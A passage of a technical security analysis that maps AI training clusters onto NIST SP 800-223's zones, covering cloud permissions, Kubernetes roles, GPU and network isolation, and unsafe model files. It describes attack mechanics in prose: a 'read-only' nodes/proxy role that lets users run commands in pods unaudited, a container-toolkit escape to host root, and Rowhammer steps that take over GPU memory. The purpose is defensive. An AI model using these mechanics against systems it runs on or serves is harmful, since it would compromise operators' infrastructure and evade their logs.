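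Some of the services that AWS assigns to the management zone are not in the management subnet. They include Identity and Access Management (IAM), which controls permissions; CloudTrail, which records requests to AWS's APIs; AWS Config, which checks the settings of cloud resources; and Systems Manager, which patches machines. Amazon runs these services outside the customer's network, and customers use them by sending requests with valid credentials. Even if the management subnet keeps an intruder away from the head node, someone with an administrator's cloud credentials can still change the subnet's rules.

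Two of these services serve more than one zone. AWS lists IAM under both access and management. It lists Systems Manager under management, for patching, but according to its guide, ordinary users can also use the service to open a session on the login node. Similarly, the secrets store appears under the access zone, although the templates use it to hold the password for Slurm's accounting database.

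The buckets belong to the data storage zone by function, but like the permission service, they have no machine in the data storage subnet. The templates add endpoints, which let machines in the private network reach such services without going over the internet. An endpoint doesn't by itself close the other routes to a bucket, so the bucket's permissions still have to do that.

The engineer who deploys the templates is also outside the zones. AWS's instructions require an account with permission to create and manage the resources, and recommend installing a command-line program to do so. A supercomputer's administrators have to go through the access zone to reach the management zone, but the AWS engineer creates both zones from outside and could later delete them the same way.

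### What "compliant" can mean

AWS calls the result "secure and compliant" in the title of its post and says the cluster "adheres to" the guidelines in SP 800-223. The layout follows those guidelines closely, but an auditor can't certify a cluster against SP 800-223 because NIST meant it as a conceptual guide. The overlay does contain requirements, but NIST didn't release a draft of it until about six months after AWS's post.

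AWS is more careful in *The plumbing*, where it warns that attaching a cluster to accounts set up for FedRAMP, the US government's authorization program for cloud services, doesn't make the cluster FedRAMP-compliant. Customers may still need to document their controls and have them audited. The same caution applies to the zone templates, especially because customers can change the templates' settings or leave out four of the six. In the post itself, AWS makes customers responsible for securing their machines, file systems, buckets and cluster settings.

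"Arranged according to the zones of SP 800-223" would be more accurate, because it describes how Amazon laid out the network without implying to buyers that anyone had tested the finished system.

### Zones at other providers

CoreWeave, Crusoe and Google Cloud don't seem to offer a comparable mapping to SP 800-223. Their responsibility guides are organized by layer, from hardware up to applications, not by zone.

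CoreWeave divides its network into three zones of its own. Zone 0 contains DPU management and the Kubernetes control plane, Zone 1 carries application data, and Zone 2 handles connections from outside. These roughly correspond to NIST's management zone, its computing and data storage zones combined, and its access zone. CoreWeave's scheme includes equipment that the customer can't reach, so it describes the provider's half of the management zone better than Amazon's template does. But it classifies network traffic, so it has no obvious place for a permission service or secrets store.

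The most complete adaptation comes from a public research site. NIST's *5th High Performance Computing Security Workshop Final Agenda* (2025) lists a May 2025 talk by Matt Williams of the University of Bristol on implementing SP 800-223 at "a greenfield AI supercomputing site." Williams is one of the engineers behind Isambard-AI. The Isambard team owns the compute nodes but rents part of the access zone, running sign-in and the public web addresses in a public cloud and keeping the login nodes in Bristol with the supercomputer.

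The team also added a fifth zone for security monitoring. It runs in a separate cloud account, and an outside company watches the alerts around the clock. NIST would put log storage and analysis in the management zone. Because the team moved them to the fifth zone, an intruder who takes over the management servers doesn't automatically control the records of the break-in.

Isambard-AI has its own hardware, but administrators run it much like a cloud. According to *Isambard-AI* (2024), they use APIs for all the services that manage the machine, and a gateway checks each request. The narrowest permission allows one type of request to one address with specified parameters. The team can therefore let an administrator perform one operation without allowing the rest, which separate subnets alone could not do.

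## Can user access and management be kept apart when both go through the same APIs?

Isambard-AI's gateway controls what administrators can do by setting permissions for each type of request. On a rented Kubernetes cluster, permissions have to provide most of the separation that separate networks provide on a supercomputer. In SP 800-223's design, ordinary users have no direct access to the management servers, and administrators reach those servers by a guarded route. A Kubernetes cluster usually has a single API server address, to which researchers, engineers, node agents and running jobs may all send requests. The server distinguishes them by the identity attached to each request, and the company's rules determine what each identity may do.

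### How the API server handles a request

Suppose the researcher at the language-model company has a Kubernetes account and wants to run a small test outside Slurm. The researcher's laptop sends a pod-creation request to the API server over an encrypted connection. According to the Kubernetes documentation, the server then puts the request through authentication, authorization and admission.

Authentication establishes who is making a request, usually from a certificate or a token. An administrator can set up several methods, and the server tries them in turn until one succeeds, rejecting the request if none does. Kubernetes keeps no list of people. It gets a user name, and sometimes a list of groups, from another system, such as the company's single sign-on. Permissions attach to the name, so Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* warns that someone who creates an account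 with a deleted user's name can inherit that user's rights. Programs running in pods also have identities, called service accounts.

The server authorizes a request by checking the user name, the requested action and the affected object against the company's rules. Clusters commonly use role-based access control. A role lists allowed actions on kinds of objects, such as creating pods, and a binding gives the role to a person, a group or a service account. If the company uses several authorization systems, approval from one is enough.

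If any admission controller rejects a request, the request fails. Admission controllers can examine the contents of an object and change or reject it. For example, they can detect that a pod requests full control of its machine, which a role can't do. But they don't act on requests that only read, so authorization is the last check when someone asks to see a stored password.

If the researcher's pod passes, the server writes its description to the database, and Kubernetes finds a machine for it.

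On a laboratory's supercomputer, a mistake in one user's permissions doesn't connect that user to the management network unless someone also plugs in a cable or reconfigures a switch. On the cluster, everyone who may use the API server already has that connection, so a mistake in a role takes effect at once.

### What a namespace separates

A namespace is a named group of objects within a cluster. The company could give its language team one namespace and its vision team another. Both teams could then have a pod called "trainer", and an engineer could write roles and network rules that apply to only one team. With suitable roles, members of the language team can't list, change or delete the vision team's pods.

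That separation covers little beyond requests to the API server. According to Kubernetes' *Multi-tenancy*, every pod can by default exchange unencrypted traffic with every other pod in the cluster and look up services in any namespace. Network policies can restrict the traffic, but they have no effect unless the cluster's network plug-in supports them.

Pods from different namespaces may also run on the same machine and share its kernel. The company can reserve machines for each team, but the teams still share the API server. According to the developers, a skilled attacker could use the permissions of one machine's node agent to reach work on other machines.

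Some objects don't belong to any namespace. They include storage volumes, the definitions that add new kinds of objects to a cluster, and the settings for webhooks, which are outside programs that the API server calls during admission. Anyone who can change these objects can affect every team.

Inside a namespace, the separation is weaker still. Permission to create pods is much broader than permission to submit a Slurm job. A Slurm job runs under the researcher's own user name, while a pod can run as any service account in its namespace and read the passwords and keys stored there. A user who can create pods therefore has, in effect, the permissions of every program in the namespace. SP 800-223 lists both Slurm and Kubernetes as schedulers, and this may be their most important security difference.

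In the company's cluster, the process that copies checkpoints to the bucket shouldn't share a namespace with researchers' experiments, because anyone who can create a pod in that namespace could use the copying process's identity.

### A role that looks read-only

Suppose the company has set up its network carefully. The API server has a private address. Researchers connect to the login pod, and engineers connect through a bastion host on another subnet. Firewall rules block researchers from reaching the machine that runs Slurm's controller. An auditor who compared the network diagram with SP 800-223 would probably be satisfied.

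The researchers then ask for a dashboard that shows how busy the GPUs are, so an engineer gives their accounts a role that can fetch status information from the machines. The role permits only the "get" action on "nodes/proxy" objects, through which the API server passes requests to the node agents.

Any researcher with the role can run commands in every pod on the machines it covers, even though the role looks read-only. The Kubernetes developers warn that the node agent accepts commands to run inside containers by this route, and that "get" permission is enough to send them. If the role covers the whole cluster, those pods include Slurm's controller. These commands also bypass admission control and the API server's audit log.

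The diagram allows all of this traffic, since researchers may contact the API server and the API server has to contact the node agents. Checking for separate administrator paths, as the overlay advises, wouldn't reveal the problem either, because the engineers' path is still separate. The flaw is one line in a role, and the fix is to delete that line and collect the GPU figures another way.

The Kubernetes developers describe eleven permissions that can give people more power than an engineer intended. Some, such as permission to impersonate other users, are obviously dangerous, but others look routine. A user who can change the labels on a namespace may be able to loosen its security rules, because Kubernetes uses those labels to decide which rules apply. Permission to list secrets reveals their contents as well as their names.

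### The control plane above the cluster

Even if the company fixes all its Kubernetes roles, it still has to secure the provider's control plane. Engineers usually send requests to that control plane over the internet, and the provider makes the changes from its side.

A cloud account with broad enough permissions can affect all four zones. It can open the login service to more outside addresses, make someone an administrator of the Kubernetes cluster, create a machine on the compute subnet, and let an outsider read the bucket. It can do all this without sending traffic through the customer's subnets, so a firewall between the zones can't block these changes.

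SP 800-223 briefly notes that if the management zone runs in a cloud, the cloud's risks apply to it too. That is true but too narrow, because the provider's control plane also reaches the other three zones, even if the company runs its own scheduler and user directory on rented virtual machines.

The two layers also depend on each other. A cloud account administrator can usually take control of the Kubernetes cluster, and pods often hold cloud credentials to reach storage. Giving a pod a narrow Kubernetes role therefore provides little protection if the pod also has a broad cloud role.

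### How often permissions are too broad

The figures below all suggest that broad permissions are common, though they measure different things and none is specific to training clusters. Much of the public evidence comes from security companies that sell remedies.

RBAC Atlas' *Threat Landscape* (2026) covers software that people install on Kubernetes. In a scan of 257 open-source projects on 18 June 2026, 171 of them, or about two-thirds, had permissions rated a critical risk. Another 54 requested no permissions, so the share among the 203 that requested any was 84%.

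These figures describe the permissions the projects request, not how companies configure their clusters. Some projects need powerful permissions to work, for instance an operator that must be allowed to create pods because it creates Slurm's. But a company that installs such software with its default settings grants those permissions, and anyone who takes over the software gets them too.

Tenable's *Cloud and AI Security Risk Report 2026* (2026) found that in 18% of organizations, AWS's AI services could take on roles with excessive permissions that Tenable rated high or critical. In 53%, accounts outside the organization could take on roles with critical excessive permissions. An organization presumably counts toward these figures if it has one such role, which may be enough for an intruder. The figures therefore don't measure how many of an organization's roles are too broad.

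Incident investigations also support this. According to Palo Alto Networks' *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), identity weaknesses played a material role in almost 90% of the cases its Unit 42 team investigated. These weaknesses include stolen passwords as well as broad permissions. Because the sample includes only organizations that had an incident, the figure is better evidence of how intruders succeed than of how many companies are exposed.

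VPN Central's *Hackers are using Kubernetes misconfigurations to move from containers into cloud accounts*, a secondhand account of Unit 42's findings, reports suspected token theft in 22% of cloud environments in 2025. Some of these cases may not be theft, since unusual use of a token can have an innocent explanation.

The intruders who broke into supercomputers in 2020 needed a software flaw to turn a researcher's login into root access. If a user's role grants too much access, an intruder may need only that user's login. A company that uses permissions to separate its zones should therefore assume that some of those permissions are wrong until it has checked them.

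### Rebuilding the boundary

In SP 800-223, Guo and colleagues expect ordinary users to reach a management-zone scheduler, such as Slurm or Kubernetes, through commands or an API. They also allow a separate web interface for submitting work, often restricted to a particular kind of application. The zone model can therefore accommodate an API between users and management, as long as the API is narrow.

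Slurm's interface is fairly narrow, but if some researchers also need Kubernetes accounts, the company has to narrow the API server's interface too.

The separation can start with the network. A private endpoint gives the API server an address that only machines on the company's private network can reach. Wiz's *Kubernetes Security Report* (2025), which draws on more than 200,000 cloud accounts, supports using one because it found that new clusters on Microsoft's Kubernetes service faced their first attack attempt within 18 minutes, and those on Amazon's within 28. Engineers can reach a private endpoint through a virtual private network with its own login, which Guo and colleagues accept as an alternative to a bastion host.

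A private endpoint keeps outsiders from reaching the API, but it doesn't distinguish a researcher from an engineer when both are inside the network. It also doesn't restrict the provider's control plane, so the company has to do that separately, for example by rejecting administrators' cloud requests from unfamiliar network addresses.

Separate cloud accounts for the cluster, its logs and its saved checkpoints provide a stronger barrier if each has different administrators. Someone who takes over the cluster's account then doesn't automatically control the others. A cloud can keep these apart better than a supercomputer can, because a supercomputer administrator's power over the compute nodes effectively extends to storage. The separation fails if one person or program has broad roles in every account, which is why Tenable's figure for outside accounts is worrying.

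Within Kubernetes, the company can stop teams from sharing an API server by giving each team its own virtual control plane or its own cluster. The Kubernetes developers suggest separate clusters, and even separate hardware, for the most demanding cases. Separate clusters cost more to run and make it harder for one team to use another's idle GPUs, and using idle GPUs is a major reason to share a cluster.

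Admission policies are a cheaper way to keep user access and management apart. A role can let researchers create pods but can't specify what kind. An admission policy can require the pods to run without special privileges or limit which service accounts they use. For users whom a company doesn't fully trust, the Kubernetes developers recommend enforcing either the Baseline or the Restricted standard. Software that manages GPUs often needs special privileges, so the company will probably have to exempt it. The company should then run that software in a namespace where researchers can't create pods.

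Admission policies can't prevent someone from reading a password that their role allows them to read. A user who controls the webhooks or the labels on a namespace may also be able to switch off the policy meant to restrict them.

The company can also limit how long engineers hold administrator rights. An engineer could do everyday work with an ordinary account, request administrator rights for a particular task and lose them an hour later. In a press release in KBI.Media's *Palo Alto Networks Unit 42 Releases Global Incident Response Report 2026*, Palo Alto Networks recommends eliminating standing administrator privileges.

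Kubernetes' built-in "system:masters" group undermines this arrangement because its members bypass every permission check, and removing a role binding doesn't revoke their access. Kubernetes' developers advise against adding anyone to it. Google Cloud's *Best practices for GKE RBAC* similarly recommends avoiding Kubernetes' default roles and groups. The company will probably still need one permanent emergency account in case its sign-on system fails, and it should set an alarm for any use of that account.

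Many companies haven't yet adopted short-lived credentials elsewhere. Datadog's *State of Cloud Security* reports that nearly half of organizations using Google's Gemini models access them with long-lived keys. On Azure, new AI resources come with such keys by default, and 97% of organizations leave that setting unchanged. These keys give access to AI services, not training clusters, but the Azure figure suggests that companies often keep a provider's default settings.

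Together, these measures can rebuild most of the boundary in SP 800-223, but it needs more upkeep than a physical one. Two physical networks usually stay separate until someone moves a cable, while a boundary made of roles can change whenever an engineer edits a role or installs new software. The overlay suggests quarterly reviews of what the management and access zones need to do, which may suit a supercomputer. On a busy cluster, a dangerous role could last for months between reviews, so the company should check roles automatically each time they change.

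### Zero trust at supercomputer centers

In one respect, Kubernetes is already closer than a traditional supercomputer to the zero trust that Guo and Tomlinson recommend. Its API server checks the identity and permissions behind each request, wherever it comes from, while a traditional supercomputer relies much more on restricting who can reach the management network.

Supercomputer centers have begun to check individual management requests. On Isambard-AI, an administrator has to be on the right network and have permission for the particular request, including its parameters. Kubernetes roles can limit which actions a user can take on which objects, but a company needs admission policies to control what a request contains.

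Karlsruhe's restrictions on SSH keys after the 2020 break-ins follow the same principle. Its keys for automated workflows, which can each run only one command, are the most useful example for a training cluster, where programs send most of the requests to the API server. A node agent can't enter a one-time code, so it has to be protected by a narrow role and a short-lived token.

These accounts, written by the centers' own staff, are good evidence that such checks are practical on a working supercomputer, but weaker evidence of how well the checks would stop an intruder.

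Zero trust also can't correct a bad rule. In the dashboard example, the API server would identify the researcher correctly, find that the role permits the request and let it through, no matter how often it repeated the check. Guo and Tomlinson say little about how operators should decide what each identity may do, which is the harder part of the work on a Kubernetes cluster.

### Whether to log management first

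The overlay gives the management zone the highest priority for logging and the access zone the next highest. This suits the API server well because it belongs to both zones. Its audit log can record which person or program made a request, when, from where and on what object. GPUs don't exchange gradients through the API server, so the log is small compared with the cluster's activity, and detailed logging shouldn't noticeably slow a training run.

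The company has to turn the audit log on and choose what it records. According to Kubernetes' *Auditing*, an API server without an audit policy file records nothing. The file sets whether each kind of request is logged not at all, as metadata only, with the request's content, or with the content of both the request and the response. Logging only metadata is safer for password requests, because a full record would copy the passwords into the log.

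Reads need particular attention because admission control doesn't cover them. On Google's managed service, the provider supplies the audit policy. Records of administrators' changes are free, but records of reads depend on the customer's settings and cost extra, according to Google Cloud's *Audit policy*. A customer trying to save money could have a full record of changes but no record of who read the secrets. The overlay lets operators drop some events to protect performance, but they shouldn't drop reads of secrets.

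The server can also lose records. Suppose it handles 100 requests a second and logs each one at two stages, producing 200 records a second. If it sends them in batches to an outside service, its buffer holds up to 10,000 records by default. If that service stops accepting records, the buffer fills in 50 seconds and the server starts to discard new ones. The overlay calls for a quick response when logging fails, but an on-call engineer is unlikely to fix the problem before records are lost.

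Kubernetes has a stricter setting that rejects a request if the server can't log its arrival. This might be too disruptive for a public website, but a training cluster can probably tolerate rejected requests for a short time, because running jobs don't need the API server for each training step. A long outage would be more serious, since Kubernetes couldn't replace failed pods. On a managed service, the customer may not be able to choose this setting.

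The overlay's ranking is less suitable for the node agents. It puts the computing zone at or near the bottom, but a command that reaches a container through the dashboard role doesn't appear in the API server's audit log, and any trace of it would probably be on the machine where it ran. Because node agents do management work on compute nodes, an operator could reasonably give their logs the same priority as management zone logs.

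The cloud provider's request logs need the same priority, because they may be the only evidence that someone changed a subnet, a role or a bucket from outside. The company should store them in an account that the cluster's engineers can't alter, much as the Isambard-AI team moved its security monitoring out of the management zone.

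## Does the computing zone isolate jobs on shared GPU nodes and networks?

Roles and admission policies determine who may start a job on a Kubernetes cluster. Once the job is running, it rarely needs the API server, so other barriers have to isolate it from other jobs. SP 800-223 defines a boundary around the computing zone but few inside it. On a rented cluster, the most important boundaries are the internal ones between containers on one machine, users of one GPU, and groups of machines on one network.

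### The software between a container and its GPUs

Containers on the same machine share its kernel, and on GPU machines they also share the host's GPU driver. On Nvidia machines, the NVIDIA Container Toolkit gives training containers access to the driver and the GPUs. Each time a GPU container starts, the toolkit sets up this access by running small helper programs, called hooks, on the host with high privileges.

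In 2025, researchers at the cloud security company Wiz found a flaw, CVE-2025-23266, that let an attacker run code through one of these hooks. Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* explains that the hook inherited environment variables from the container image. These are named settings that a program receives when it starts, and one standard Linux variable makes the program load an extra library first. The hook also ran with the container's files as its working directory, so the attacker could put the library in the image. A three-line file was enough to build such an image, and anyone who got the image to run became root on the host as soon as the container started.

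The flaw has a severity score of 9.0 out of 10. It affects toolkit versions up to 1.17.7, although those before 1.17.5 are vulnerable only in one operating mode. Version 1.17.8 fixes it, and operators who couldn't upgrade immediately could disable the faulty hook.

Sources disagree about which versions of the GPU Operator, the package that installs the toolkit on Kubernetes clusters, are affected. Wiz lists versions up to 25.3.1, while the public vulnerability record, GCVE's *CVE-2025-23266* (2025), lists versions up to 25.3.0. The record is probably right, because Wiz's instructions for adding the patched toolkit are for versions older than 25.3.1. Cluster administrators can confirm whether they are affected by checking which toolkit version is on their machines. The record also includes an assessment from 18 July 2025, three days after Nvidia's security bulletin, that lists no exploitation.

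A newer flaw in the same toolkit became public on 1 July 2026. According to Lutra Security's *CVE-2026-24260* (2026), it affects the toolkit up to version 1.19.0 and the GPU Operator up to 26.3.1. It is a race condition, which lets an attacker change something after the software checks it but before the software uses it. Red Hat's *CVE-2026-24260* gives it a score of 8.5 and names 1.19.1 as a fixed version. The attack is difficult, but it requires only low privileges and no mistake by anyone else. Red Hat offers no workaround, so operators have to upgrade.

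Counting a similar escape that Wiz disclosed in 2024, the same component has had at least three serious flaws in about two years. An intruder who escaped a container and gained root on one of the language-model company's GPU machines could read the training job's memory and use the node agent's identity. On a typical parallel file system, the intruder could also claim to be any user.

Wiz concludes that containers are not a strong security barrier and recommends adding at least one strong barrier, such as a virtual machine. Wiz sells cloud security, but the toolkit's record supports the advice. A virtual machine has its own kernel, so an attacker who escapes from a container must still break through the hypervisor. An operator who runs Kubernetes directly on physical servers can get a comparable barrier by assigning each server to only one customer at a time.

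### What a job leaves behind

A job's weights, gradients and training examples may remain in GPU memory after it ends. The overlay requires operators to clear accelerators before the next user gets them, but it doesn't specify a method. In SP 800-223, Guo and colleagues suggest resetting the GPUs and working with vendors on "management hooks to sanitize the GPU". The second suggestion implies that in 2024 centers could not simply rely on built-in tools to clear GPUs.

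NIST doesn't specify which of a GPU's memories a reset should clear, so an operator should test what the reset clears. One job can fill the GPU's memory with a recognizable pattern and end. After the reset, a job run as another user can reserve as much memory as possible and search it for the pattern. The operator should repeat the test after each driver upgrade. The test covers only the memory that an ordinary program can read, so the GPU's caches and small on-chip memories may need separate tests.

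Running Slurm on Kubernetes creates another problem. In the Slinky design, a worker pod stays on its machine and runs many Slurm jobs, so users don't even get the fresh container that replacing the pod between jobs would provide. Because Kubernetes doesn't clean up between one researcher's job and the next, the company has to add the cleanup to Slurm, which can run a script on each node when a job ends.

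If a reset takes one minute, it uses about 0.1% of the GPU's time after a 12-hour job and 17% after a five-minute test. A company could reasonably skip the reset between two tests by the same researcher and require it whenever the user or project changes.

A GPU reset doesn't clean the node's main memory, local disks or firmware, which need separate treatment.

### Attacks on a GPU that several programs share

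Clearing memory at the end of a job doesn't help if two users' programs share the GPU while they run. The programs can take turns in short time slices or run simultaneously through Nvidia's Multi-Process Service. In both cases, the GPU relies on page tables to keep their memory separate. A page table translates the addresses a program uses into physical locations in memory, and a program can't reach a location that its table doesn't contain.

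Rowhammer attacks, which flip bits by repeatedly accessing neighboring rows of memory, can corrupt those tables. An attacker has to work fast, because the GDDR6 memory found on many workstation GPUs restores the charge in each row every 32 milliseconds.

The first experiments on GPUs produced very few bit flips. *GPUHammer* (2025) reports eight across four memory banks of an RTX A6000, after each bank was hammered for a total of 30 hours. It reports none on a laptop's RTX 3080 or on an A100, a data center GPU that uses HBM2e, a different type of memory.

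*GPUBreach* (Lin, Yan and colleagues, 2026) turned such rare flips into control of the whole GPU. Its program first finds a row with a weak cell and steers one of its own page tables onto that row. It hammers the neighboring rows until a bit flips and a table entry points to the wrong place. It repeats these steps until the entry points to a page that the program controls. Then it frees that page and gets the driver to put another page table there. The program can now edit its own address translations, so it can read and write all of the GPU's memory.

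On an A6000, Lin and colleagues used this to steal secret keys from Nvidia's post-quantum cryptography library and to read a language model's weights. They also cut the accuracy of image and other models from as much as 80% to zero by changing a single instruction in a mathematics library. In another attack, they used the GPU's access to the host to corrupt the driver's data and gain root access. The IOMMU, hardware that limits which parts of main memory a device can reach, didn't stop them, because the driver trusts some data that the GPU is allowed to write. This last attack works even when nobody else is using the GPU.

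They had turned off error-correcting code (ECC), which stores extra bits to repair one flipped bit in a small block of memory and detect two. This setting was realistic, because two cloud providers rented out such GPUs with ECC off by default. ECC can slow these GPUs by up to 10% and takes up about 6% of their memory.

Nvidia recommends ECC as the main defense, but Lin, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *GPUThor*, found a way around it. Earlier attacks had spent as much effort on decoy rows, which distract the chip's built-in protection, as on the rows next to the target. GPUs also merge repeated requests that come from the same group of threads, which makes it hard to favor one row. By spreading the requests over several groups and timing them around the chip's protective refreshes, the researchers activated the rows that mattered about 6.6 times as intensively. The number of flips increased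 enormously:

| Attack | GPU | Bit flips per gigabyte |
| --- | --- | --- |
| *GPUHammer* | RTX A6000 | 16 |
| *GPUBreach* | RTX A6000 | 45 |
| *GPUThor* | RTX A6000 | 114,488 |
| *GPUThor* | RTX A5000 | 377,552 |
| *GPUThor* | RTX A4500 | 75,024 |
| *GPUThor* | RTX A4000 | 72,768 |

The GPUThor counts are from tests with ECC off. With so many flips, some land in the same 16-byte block, where ECC can't repair them. Lin and colleagues found 387 double flips and two triple flips in four banks on each GPU. ECC may "repair" a triple flip to the wrong value without reporting an error. It detects a double flip, but the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop the program, which can use the corrupted value before then. The researchers still gained elevated privileges on the A6000 with ECC on.

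An attacker who only wants to cause disruption has an easier task. Each double flip stops every program on the GPU until someone resets the GPU. Double flips happened about once an hour on the A6000, and Lin and colleagues estimate one every 20 minutes on the A5000. Recovery in a cloud can take up to 20 minutes, so an attacker could keep an A5000 out of service up to about half the time. After nine such errors in one memory bank, the owner can return the GPU to Nvidia as defective.

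All the successful attacks were on workstation GPUs with GDDR6 memory. Large training clusters generally use server GPUs with high-bandwidth memory, and Lin and colleagues knew of no demonstrated attack on those when they wrote *GPUBreach*. The negative result on the A100 is weak evidence of safety, because the test covered only one GPU and used a method thousands of times less productive than the latest one. Nvidia's security notice suggests that several generations may be vulnerable, including the Hopper and Blackwell GPUs now common in training. The danger is established for rented workstation GPUs, and operators should no longer treat ECC as sufficient protection.

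### How RDMA gets past the kernel

Training jobs on different machines share the fast network, where RDMA moves most of the permission checking from the kernel to the network card. Before two processes exchange gradients, each uses its own kernel to register a region of memory with the card. The kernel confirms that the process may use that memory, and the card issues a key for the region. The process sends the key and the memory address to its partner on the other machine. The partner's later requests go directly to that process's network card, which checks the key and reads or writes the memory without involving the receiving machine's kernel.

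The kernel therefore controls which memory a process can share but doesn't inspect the transfers. Kubernetes network policies can stop one team's pods from contacting another's, but they usually work by filtering traffic in the kernel, so they don't filter RDMA traffic. The company could have a correct policy separating its language and vision teams and still leave the fast network open between them.

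The keys offer limited protection against a hostile machine on the same network. Each request includes the key, normally unencrypted, so an attacker who can capture traffic and forge packets may be able to use it. In SP 800-223, Guo and colleagues warn that a rogue machine that can mount the file system could also spoof packets on the high-speed network. A supercomputing center can keep rogue machines off that network because it owns all the machines, but a provider that rents whole servers gives its customers root access to machines already on it.

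### Partitions and virtual networks

Providers therefore divide the fast network among their customers. On InfiniBand, a central program called the subnet manager assigns ports to partitions. Each packet carries its partition's number, and a port drops packets from partitions it doesn't belong to. The number has 15 bits, which allows more than 32,000 partitions. A port can also be a limited member of a partition, which means it can exchange data only with full members. For example, if the storage servers are full members and the customers' machines are limited members, customers can reach storage but not each other.

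Ethernet, which Guo and Tomlinson describe as scalable and cost-effective, can also carry RDMA, using RDMA over Converged Ethernet. Virtual networks separate the traffic. An ordinary VLAN tag has a 12-bit ID, enough for about 4,000 networks. Large clouds need more, so they often wrap each frame in another packet with a 24-bit network ID, enough for about 16 million. The switch or a DPU should add this ID, because if the server added it, a customer with root access could change it.

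The separate physical networks that NIST recommends keep administrators' commands, users' logins and computing traffic apart, but all users' jobs share the same high-performance network. An AI data center with several tenants therefore needs both these networks and partitions, which separate one tenant's jobs from another's.

Anyone who controls the subnet manager or the switches can merge partitions in moments, because partitions exist only as settings, whereas joining two separate physical networks requires moving a cable or taking over a machine connected to both. On InfiniBand, a customer with root on a server may try to send configuration commands from the server's network card, so the provider has to protect the fabric's settings with a management key that customers don't know.

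Partitions also don't divide the network's capacity. A tenant can slow other tenants by filling the links they share. Because a training step waits for the slowest exchange, congestion on one link can delay hundreds of GPUs. Guo and Tomlinson mention performance isolation among tenants as one consideration in choosing a network, but they don't explain how to achieve it.

### Management controllers on rented machines

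NIST's separate management network is meant to ensure that only administrators can reach the small controller inside each server. Guo and Tomlinson keep this arrangement for AI data centers. But a customer who rents a whole server may be able to reach the controller from inside the machine, which the separate network can't prevent. The operating system can usually communicate with the controller through an internal connection, which administrators use for tasks such as reading temperatures and setting the controller's network address. On many servers, root can use this connection without the controller's password and can even create a new administrator account on the controller.

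In a laboratory, this hardly matters because the people with root also manage the controllers. On a rented server, the customer has root, and the provider depends on the controller to reclaim the machine. A malicious customer could leave behind an account or altered firmware that gives access to the next customer's system. If the management network lets controllers contact one another, an attacker could also use one compromised controller to reach many servers.

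The provider can disable or filter the internal connection, stop controllers from contacting one another, and verify or reinstall their firmware between customers. Other components need checking too. Guo and Tomlinson note that network cards, GPUs and storage controllers also have firmware that runs below the operating system with high privileges.

A customer can't confirm much of this from inside the server, because altered firmware can misreport its own state. The best available evidence is a signed report from a hardware root of trust, together with a contract stating what the provider checks between rentals. Customers who rent virtual machines are less exposed, since a well-configured hypervisor blocks their access to the controller.

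### Is internal encryption impractical?

The overlay lets centers leave internal traffic unencrypted on private networks because encryption may not be practical yet. Guo and colleagues give no measurements to support this, but some arithmetic suggests when encryption is impractical.

Take a model with 7 billion weights and 16-bit gradients, so that a full set of gradients is 14 gigabytes. In a common form of all-reduce, the GPUs form a ring and pass pieces of the gradients around it. With N GPUs, each one sends

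2 × (N − 1) / N × 14 GB

in every training step, which is about 28 gigabytes on the company's 512 GPUs. Over a 400-gigabit connection, this takes a little over half a second.

The overlay is right if the encryption has to run in software. A machine with eight GPUs, each with its own 400-gigabit port, can send 400 gigabytes a second. If one processor core can encrypt 5 gigabytes a second, the machine would need 80 cores to encrypt outgoing data at full speed and about as many to decrypt incoming data. The data would also have to pass through the main processor, which RDMA is designed to avoid.

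Network cards that encrypt data in hardware weaken the case considerably. MACsec, a standard for encrypting Ethernet links, adds up to 32 bytes to a frame, or less than 1% if the frame carries 4,096 bytes of data. The effect on training also depends on how long the GPUs wait for the network. If waiting takes up a fraction f of each step, and encryption makes the transfers k times as long, each step takes at least

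1 + f × (k − 1)

times as long as before. With f at 20%, hardware encryption that adds 1% to transfer times would lengthen a step by only 0.2%. A method that made transfers five times as long would lengthen it by 80%. The real increase could be larger, because transfers that used to finish during the calculation might now delay it.

The formula also shows why a test of confidential computing on one GPU is a poor guide to performance on a cluster. A single GPU encrypts only the data it exchanges with the host. When hundreds of GPUs train one model, they must also protect the gradients they exchange at every step, unless the links do so in hardware. An operator should therefore measure its own training job with and without encryption, on the number of GPUs the job will use.

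The choice of method also depends on whom the company distrusts. MACsec encrypts each link separately, so the switches handle unencrypted data. It protects against someone who taps a cable, but a company that doesn't trust its provider needs end-to-end encryption between machines. Because the speed penalty depends so much on the hardware, it is better for operators to justify the overlay's exception with a measurement than to apply it by default, at least where strangers share the network.

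### One developer or many tenants

Suppose the language-model company rents its 64 machines for a year and shares them with nobody. Only colleagues can read data left in a GPU's memory, and they may already be allowed to read the same files. Everyone on the company's network partition works for the company. The provider's other customers matter mainly because they may use the machines before and after the rental, so the company should concentrate on checking the firmware when it receives the machines and erasing its data before it returns them.

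The company still needs barriers inside the cluster. One researcher's stolen password shouldn't give an intruder access to every project, and GPUBreach showed that a single malicious program could take over a machine even when no other jobs were running on it. But the company can set those barriers between projects with different access rights and accept less separation within a team.

If the provider instead assigns the same machines to several customers each day, each new job may belong to a different customer. The provider then needs to give each customer a separate partition and either a virtual machine or a whole server, and to verify that the GPUs are reset at every handover. Encryption inside the network also becomes much more valuable. Guo and colleagues said this kind of system might need a separate overlay.

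One of these measures, a rule against sharing machines, suits large training jobs. A job on 512 GPUs already uses all eight GPUs in each of its machines, so the rule leaves none idle. A one-GPU experiment, however, would leave seven idle. A provider could give large jobs whole machines and keep a few machines with stronger isolation for small jobs.

### Model files that run code

Even a cluster with one owner runs code its owner didn't write. AI developers routinely download trained models, and some model files can run code when a program opens them. The overlay dismisses SC-18, the control on mobile code, because such code is rare on supercomputers, a reason that may hold for weather simulations but fits AI work less well.

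The usual cause is pickle, Python's built-in format for saving objects. A pickle file contains instructions for rebuilding the saved objects, and those instructions can call functions that start programs or send data over the network. PyTorch has long used pickle to save models, so a researcher who thinks a checkpoint contains only numbers may run a stranger's code by loading it. Some published models also come with Python files that the loading software can download and run.

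Guo and Tomlinson report that incidents involving malicious models on sharing sites such as Hugging Face have increased significantly. They also cite a criminal group called NullBulge, which tampered with code on Hugging Face and GitHub in 2024. A file sent from one machine to another that runs code on arrival fits the ordinary meaning of mobile code, so SC-18 should apply to AI clusters.

Malicious code in a model file runs inside the training container with the researcher's permissions. It couldn't have used the 2025 toolkit flaw on its own, because the attacker's setting had to be in place before the container started. But it could read whatever the job can read and try to become root through a kernel flaw or a Rowhammer attack.

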